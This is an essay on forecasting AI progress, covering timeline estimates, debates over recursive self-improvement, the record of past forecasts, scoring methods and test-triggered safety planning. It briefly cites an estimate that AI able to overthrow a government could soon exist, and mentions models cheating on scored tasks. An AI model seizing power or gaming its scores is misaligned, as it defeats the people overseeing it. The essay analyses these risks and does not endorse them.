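One person could, without contradiction, expect AI to take over coding in 2028, AI research in 2029 and every kind of office work in 2035. Some people also give dates for AI's effects rather than its abilities. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the first major impact on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

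The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which experts gave an 80% chance. Under the same condition, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is closer to 2057.

Different definitions don't explain the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. Lifland and colleagues see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which would take more ability than the panel's AGI. The panel's conditions on cost and availability could add some years, but probably not decades. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report on faster research at Anthropic and most of the year's results in mathematics, so its members may have changed their minds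 since.

### Why some expect AI to take over AI research soon

In the November update, all the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group extended several trends and ran its full model many times with different inputs. It kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, a figure based on the group's interpretation of METR's estimate.

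| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep the matching runs | February 2027 |

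The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, including its staff's own estimates. Several omit any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. The full model's date may instead be too early. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so the group discarded over 96% of the runs and kept the most extreme. If METR's estimate is too high, February 2027 is probably too early.

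Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of the argument rests on mathematics, where models went from being unreliable at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Models have contributed much less to the new concepts and theories that mathematicians also want. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which they can test by experiment without any theory.

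Patel adds that important advances in AI have often combined existing ideas. One researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier using what was already known. A system that persistently tries combinations from many fields might find such advances much faster than people, even if it rarely has an original idea.

Others who take fast progress seriously are less confident about 2027. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

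### Bottlenecks and long delays

Erdil expects AI to keep improving quickly, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. The fastest forecasts depend on AI continuing to make research more efficient with roughly the same chips and real-world data, until years of progress happen in months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is weak.

A second reason for delay is that new technology depends on changes elsewhere. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI to steam power in the Industrial Revolution. That revolution also depended on simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Very capable AI would likewise be only one of several changes that transform the economy. Erdil's predicted date seems to have moved closer since then, unless "full automation", as used in 2026, means something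 different from "AGI", as used in 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI research, such as compute, from limits on using AI, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are severe, AI gradually automates more of the economy, including chip production, and improves over decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario argues in reply that about half of recent progress came from better methods, so if AI makes methods improve ten times as fast, overall progress is still five times as fast even with no growth in compute. This reply addresses only the limits on research, and it assumes that methods can improve ten times as fast without more chips for experiments.

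Tadepalli identifies another gap in the case for 2027. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still lack the data needed to become an expert lawyer, manager or biologist. METR studied AI research at one company, so its report is no evidence that an AI would progress quickly from expertise in that research to expertise in every other field.

### What some researchers think is missing

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models are a dead end. He left Meta to develop "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model learns how the physical world behaves and predicts what an action would cause.

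By October 2026, LeCun had accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argues that code and mathematics form fairly predictable sequences, whereas most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. This argument is strong for robots and perception but weaker for work that people do entirely on computers.

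*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes an experiment by LeCun and Randall Balestriero in which a small model reportedly represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This result challenges the idea that size matters most. Showing that language models are a dead end would also require a world model that can do useful tasks they can't.

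Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a middle position. He told Patel in November 2025 that the years of progress through scale were giving way to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people. He expected current methods to keep improving without reaching human-like learning, and thought a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away, between 2030 and 2045. That range includes both Patel's date and Erdil's.

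Many AI researchers shared these doubts. In a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect AGI soon, for example if they expected AI to invent the missing method in 2027. The survey also predates most of the large-scale reinforcement learning described earlier, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that counted as a current approach.

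The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart covers only software, requires only 50% success and doesn't show why models improved. He credits much of the recent progress to conventional tools, such as programs that run code or check proofs, rather than to larger language models. He also warns against assuming that exponential growth will continue indefinitely, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months soon grows more slowly.

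After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of proof checking that works nowhere else. OpenAI had published too little about its method for outsiders to tell which. By November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged that models might be getting more reliable, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the money companies are investing.

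### The case for a wide range

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically. The best argument for such a wide range is how uncertain the experts themselves are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variance in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If all the experts agreed on a central estimate, the spread would still be about 70% as wide, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%.

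The AI Futures Project's revisions also support giving a wide range. In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected the automation of coding in mid-2028. By November, the group expected automated AI research, a harder milestone, in 2027. Both forecasts may have been reasonable at the time, but an April range that excluded the November forecast would have been too narrow. A wide range is most useful when it comes with probabilities, because developers and legislators can't plan much around "anything from a slowdown to an explosion".

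### Whether checkable tasks lead to judgement

Patel thinks AI can become generally capable by getting better at tasks a program can score. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming problems, and later proved useful in many other fields. Cindy Wu, whose objection appears in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), argues that someone first has to turn vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work of building AGI.

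Patel replies that good scores already exist. Researchers can measure loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Loss is the weakest of these examples, since models with the same loss can have very different abilities. The other two are closer to what people mean by intelligence, but researchers can have a test without knowing how to build a model that passes it.

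Work that developers have not specifically trained models to do would be a good test of the two views. In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos Preview could do less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. If models in 2027 and 2028 can do most such jobs, including kinds that are hard to grade automatically, Patel's view becomes more likely. Marcus's view becomes more likely if scores on these jobs stay low while scores in mathematics and programming keep rising. The blind comparison of designs by models and people, suggested in the previous section, would also help test the two views.

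Some impressive results would not show which side is right. Erdil, for example, expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, so success would not be evidence against Erdil's later dates. A model that learned an unfamiliar game in as few hours as a person needs would be more informative, because slow learning is one of the main weaknesses that Kokotajlo expects to disappear.

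### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The main evidence for this feedback loop is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Tadepalli points out that part of this speedup could come from more compute for experiments, as opposed to training. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model that Tadepalli cites, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

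Tadepalli estimates that a speed-up in line with OpenAI's survey would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. If the two effects roughly multiply, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but well below its central estimate of 2. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat larger than the survey implies, so the evidence is consistent with either a modest or a strong feedback loop.

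The clearest test would be to repeat METR's assessment in 2027 and publish the growth of experimental compute alongside it. If the pace rose from twice the old rate to three or four times while experimental compute stayed on trend, the AI Futures Project's case would be much stronger. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate even though AI was doing far more of the research, Erdil's case would be much stronger.

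Competition between companies provides weaker evidence. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company with the best internal models should pull ahead. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recent return to the front, with internal results closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's, suggests that AI's help with research isn't yet decisive. But Anthropic may have much stronger unreleased models, and all the leading companies could be speeding up together.

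### Whether developers still need a new method

This question depends partly on the previous one. Kokotajlo accepts that today's models learn inefficiently from data, but expects AI systems to fix this quickly once they can do AI research themselves. If so, superintelligence could be near, as he believes, even if LeCun is right that a new method is necessary.

Robots offer a way to test LeCun's view over the next two years. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to be able to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed within a year. If systems built on language models can do many unfamiliar household jobs after a little practice, LeCun's argument will be much weaker. His argument will be stronger if those systems need large amounts of new data for every job while world models learn from a few examples.

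People on both sides should say in advance what would count as a new method. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems greatly changed what models could do, but the models were still transformers and still started with ordinary pretraining. One person could call that a breakthrough and another could call it more scaling. A clearer question is whether the best system of 2028 still gets most of its knowledge by predicting text.

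## How past forecasts turned out, and how wide to set the range

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too slow, in one case by 28 years. Some were about right, and a few company leaders expected too much too soon. This record is a good reason to widen the range toward faster progress, but it is too short to show by how much.

### Forecasts and their outcomes

Most of the forecasts below come from four reviews. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) grades a contest that began in August 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the answers of 421 survey participants. Todd's October 2026 review looks back at 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The table also includes a forecast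 from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, is 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did | Reached in July 2025 |
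| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Survey participants, around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| The same participants | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| The same participants | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
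| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, early 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Probably not reached |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The largest AI company has an annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters, 2025 | Little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Little effect |
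| Cotra, January 2026 | Best time horizon is 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February |

### Forecasts that were too slow

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than two years after the December 2024 survey of researchers, all of whom had published at leading conferences. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because having new ideas seemed very different from solving hard problems with known answers. In 2025, the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

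Forecasts of the same event can look good or bad depending on the date in the question. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025 (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*). It didn't, but it solved one only 14 months after the deadline. The median forecast on a separate Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), was December 2035, although only 17 people answered and the question set a stricter standard, requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

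Todd's forecasts for benchmarks were also much too low. Todd predicted a top score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, but the best model had already scored 53% a year earlier. The forecast for FrontierMath was 97% in 2030, and the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of these forecasts lay halfway between the old trend and the new one.

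Steinhardt's contest shows how much a single result can matter. When it began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The paper that reported 50.3% came out on the date the forecasts were for. If it had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Progress on two of the contest's three other benchmarks, including MMLU, was faster than forecast. It was slower on the third, which tested whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

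A year later, forecasters did better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that he forecast results on MATH and MMLU himself after the first surprise, and that both fell near the middle of his predicted range. Metaculus users did slightly better. Forecasters can evidently learn from their errors, at least while progress continues at about the same pace.

### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

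At the start of 2025, some researchers thought that far more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress that year. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt writes that this could have meant a time horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. He therefore lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years.

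That correction probably went too far. METR later revised its tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to about three and a half hours. If the best horizon had doubled every 170 days from there, it would have reached 7.4 hours by February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours that month, but the interval started at 5.3, so the difference was within measurement error. Still, the eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had considered a fast case seems to have arrived only about six months late.

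The AI Futures Project checks its *AI 2027* scenario by estimating the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a quantity takes ten months to reach the level it reaches after seven in the scenario, its pace is 70%. A milestone 21 months into the scenario would take 28 months at a pace of 75% and 35 months at 60%. In August 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70–90%.

This figure depends on how the graders average. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65% after first averaging within categories such as revenue and compute. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Both figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. The August review left out some of the older predictions, which may explain part of the rise since February.

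When the authors published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% does not mean they were overconfident. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was less accurate about politics. It predicted that China would combine its AI companies into one project by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

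Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same contrast in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, which mostly didn't happen. Forecasters can extend a trend to predict training compute, but they have no similar trend for how governments will react.

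Company leaders, by contrast, have predicted progress slightly too early. Todd found that when they said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18. Amodei said that AI might be writing essentially all code by about March 2026. Greenblatt doubts that the share of code AI writes is a useful measure, because AI can write most of the lines without making engineers much more productive.

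Anthropic's main prediction, made in March 2025, is still open. The company expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance and worked out the milestones it would require. By September 2026, agents at Anthropic would have to complete most engineering tasks that would take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Anthropic's agents may be better, and the two standards differ, but the gap is so large that progress is probably behind schedule.

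*Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions and rates three as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fall out of use.

Forecasters correctly predicted little effect on GDP and employment, even though many of them had badly underestimated the models' abilities. Forecasters who are wrong about benchmarks can therefore still be right about the wider economy. Revenue is an exception, since they underestimated it as well as benchmark performance.

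### What the record proves

Ten forecasts that were too slow are much weaker evidence than ten separate mistakes would be. Progress on many benchmarks sped up in 2024 for largely the same reason, when developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. A forecaster who missed that change would have been too low on nearly all of them. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information about a general bias as

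n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and an assumed correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8.

The choice of questions also affects how biased forecasts appear. People tend to write questions about benchmarks on which they expect interesting progress, and reviewers like to write about surprises. A broader set gives a more balanced result. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked 69 forecasts about AI and found no overall bias. Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of those questions had little to do with language models, such as one about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

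Forecasters also don't underestimate technological progress in general. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million.

The record also covers a short period, since nearly all the recent forecasts are for 2025 and 2026, when progress stayed on the faster trend. Shifting every forecast a long way towards faster progress would be a mistake if chips, power or money ran short. A modest shift makes sense for tasks that a program can check, but the record gives no reason to shift forecasts about politics or most economic effects.

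In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than experts on AI questions, but the two groups' accuracy was nearly the same across all topics. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. The median still did not beat extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can therefore start with the trend and depart from it only for a stated reason.

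### How to score a forecast

An 80% range should contain the outcome about four times in five. In the 2025 survey, participants could add such ranges to their answers, and Epoch AI counted how many contained the true value.

| Question | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 87% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 87% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 86% |
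| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern about technology | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

The 906 ranges behind the table were tested against only seven outcomes, one per row, so the average of 77% is less impressive than it looks. Even with ten independent questions, a forecaster whose 80% ranges were perfectly calibrated would have a 12% chance of capturing six or fewer outcomes.

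Counting hits also favors vague forecasts, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the score. The log score avoids this by using the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is 0. On gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and score −3.8, while the experts gave 8.6% and score −2.5. A forecast of 50% would have scored −0.7, as it does whatever the outcome, so someone who always says 50% avoids very bad scores but never gets a good one.

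A forecasting record is hard to judge if the forecasts didn't come with probabilities. The State of AI Report graded its own 69 yearly predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is impressive or poor depends on how likely the predictions seemed at the time.

When something grows by multiplying, forecasters should measure error as a ratio, or on a log scale. Suppose the best time horizon turns out to be 24 hours, and one person had forecast 12 hours and another 36. Both were off by 12 hours, but the first was off by a full doubling and the second by only about 0.6 of one. If horizons double every four months, the first forecast was off by four months and the second by a little over two.

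Ratios also make it possible to compare errors in forecasts of different quantities. In the 2025 survey, actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the true figure was about 0.6%. That forecast was 3.2 times the true figure, so the overestimate was the larger error.

Errors in forecasting test scores are better measured in odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, because scores cannot pass 100%. The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, and its forecast for OSWorld, 60% against an actual 72.6%, was nearly 13 points too low. The second error is almost twice as large in points, but the two are about equal in odds, where the first forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7 and the second too low by a factor of 1.8.

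Todd made this kind of mistake in early 2025 by not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects equal gains in percentage points will predict progress that is too slow while scores are low and too fast when they approach 100%.

### Setting a range

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 161 points and the pace of growth at 15 points a year. If that pace continues, the best score will reach 191 points in August 2028. The range around a forecast like this has to allow for errors in today's measurements, uncertainty about the rate of growth, and the chance that a new method or a shortage changes the pace.

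Measurement error comes first. The published interval for Gemini 3 Pro was about 3.5 points either way at 95%, which is about 2 points at 80%. For growth, suppose that the forecaster is 80% confident in a pace between 10 and 20 points a year. Over two years, this adds an uncertainty of 10 points either way. The two errors are independent and will rarely both be extreme, so the forecaster adds their squares and takes the square root:

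√(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.

The range is then 181 to 201 points. Measurement error hardly affects it, but it would be the larger of the two sources of error for a forecast less than five months ahead.

Measurement uncertainty matters far more for time horizons. The top of Cotra's 60% range for the end of 2026 was 2.7 times the bottom, while METR's first interval for the best model of the time implies a 60% range with a ratio of 2.8. Cotra's range therefore left little room for uncertainty about growth. Cotra abandoned the forecast within two months.

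The third step is to consider whether the pace of progress might change. The transformer arrived in 2017 and the first well-known reasoning model in 2024. If methods this important arrive every seven years on average, the chance of at least one within two years is 1 − e^(−2/7), or 25%. However, a single gap is very weak evidence for that rate. Greenblatt estimates that methods that break the trend in automated programming arrive about once every ten years, which gives 18%. Smaller improvements do not count, because the trend already includes them.

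In the table, a new method doubles the pace halfway through the two years. In the slowdown case, a shortage of chips, power or money halves the pace from the start, and the 15% chance of this is a guess.

| Case | Chance | Central forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 15% | 176 | 166–186 |
| Trend continues | 60% | 191 | 181–201 |
| New method | 25% | 206 | 196–216 |
| **All cases together** | | **192** | **177–209** |

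The median barely moves, but the range grows from 20 points to 32, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Publishing all three cases also makes the forecast easier to revise. If a new method appears in 2027, readers can use the row for that case without starting again.

Before relying on the procedure, the forecaster should test it on past results. In May 2024, the best model scored about 128 points, and Ho and colleagues later estimated that scores had been rising by about 8 points a year up to then. With the same relative uncertainty about growth, the trend alone would have given a range of 136 to 146 for November 2025. Adding the other two cases would have raised the top of the range to about 149, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, about 5 points higher.

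One miss does not discredit the method, because an 80% range should miss one time in five. But this miss was large, and it happened because the pace doubled almost immediately instead of halfway through. A 95% range for 2028 should therefore allow for an immediate doubling, which would bring the index to 221.

Forecasters also have to allow for mistakes in their own models. Steinhardt notes that most beginners make their 95% ranges too narrow. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the group's model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Eli Lifland moved the dates later for similar reasons. He had made the same kind of adjustment in an earlier forecast, and it had helped.

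Both changes allowed only for slower progress. Less than three months later, METR's report implied a far larger speed-up than the group had expected. When forecasters don't know in which direction they might be wrong, they should widen the range at both ends.

### Planning under a wide range

A developer that expects a dangerous ability in 2027 and one that expects it in 2030 can follow the same plan if the plan depends on test results instead of dates. The simplest version is to test models each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, such as four. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, it quadruples about every five months. If AI doubles the pace of progress, it quadruples about every two and a half months, and the tests automatically become more frequent.

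Tests at fixed dates lack this advantage. If tests are six months apart, effective compute grows about 5.5-fold between them at the usual pace and 30-fold at twice that pace. Testing after each fourfold increase also suits the range of early-warning methods, since Snell and colleagues could predict jumps in ability at most about 4.3 times ahead in compute. A developer can apply the same rule during a long training run by testing saved copies of the model.

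**Safety margins.** Safeguards take time to build, so work on them has to start before a model reaches the dangerous level. Let H be the time horizon at which an ability becomes dangerous, T the time needed to prepare, d the shortest plausible doubling time, and m the factor by which the measurement may be too low. Work should start at a measured horizon of

H / (m × 2^(T/d)).

In an invented example, the danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours, and safeguards take four months to prepare. Horizons might double every three months, and the measured horizon might be half the true one. Work should then start when the measured horizon reaches 32 hours, which is 160 divided by 2 for the measurement error and by about 2.5 for growth during the four months. If the measurement is exact and horizons double only every seven months, the safeguards will be ready about a year early. A developer can weigh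 the drawbacks of being a year early against the harm that a late safeguard would allow.

In a conditional plan, a developer decides in advance what it will do after each possible result. For example, it might continue training if tests find no dangerous abilities, add safeguards if the results are unclear, and stop if tests find such abilities before the safeguards are ready. Deciding beforehand matters because the more capable a model turns out to be, the more the developer loses by stopping.

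Anthropic's current policy contains part of such a plan. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily news summary, the company delayed training its next model in November 2026 over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, it grows about 14% in two weeks, or 30% at twice the pace. The wait therefore sacrifices little progress while giving people time to examine results. Two weeks is too short to build a safeguard that takes four months, so the policy needs a rule for which findings would extend the wait. OpenAI has also called for a slower pace, but has not committed to specific measures that outsiders could check.

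Deliberate delays also affect how to grade forecasts. The AI Futures Project now predicts what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. If companies hold back and a milestone arrives two years late, the forecast may still have been right about the technology. Forecasters who state such a condition should say how they will check whether it held, for instance by comparing the growth of training compute with its earlier trend.
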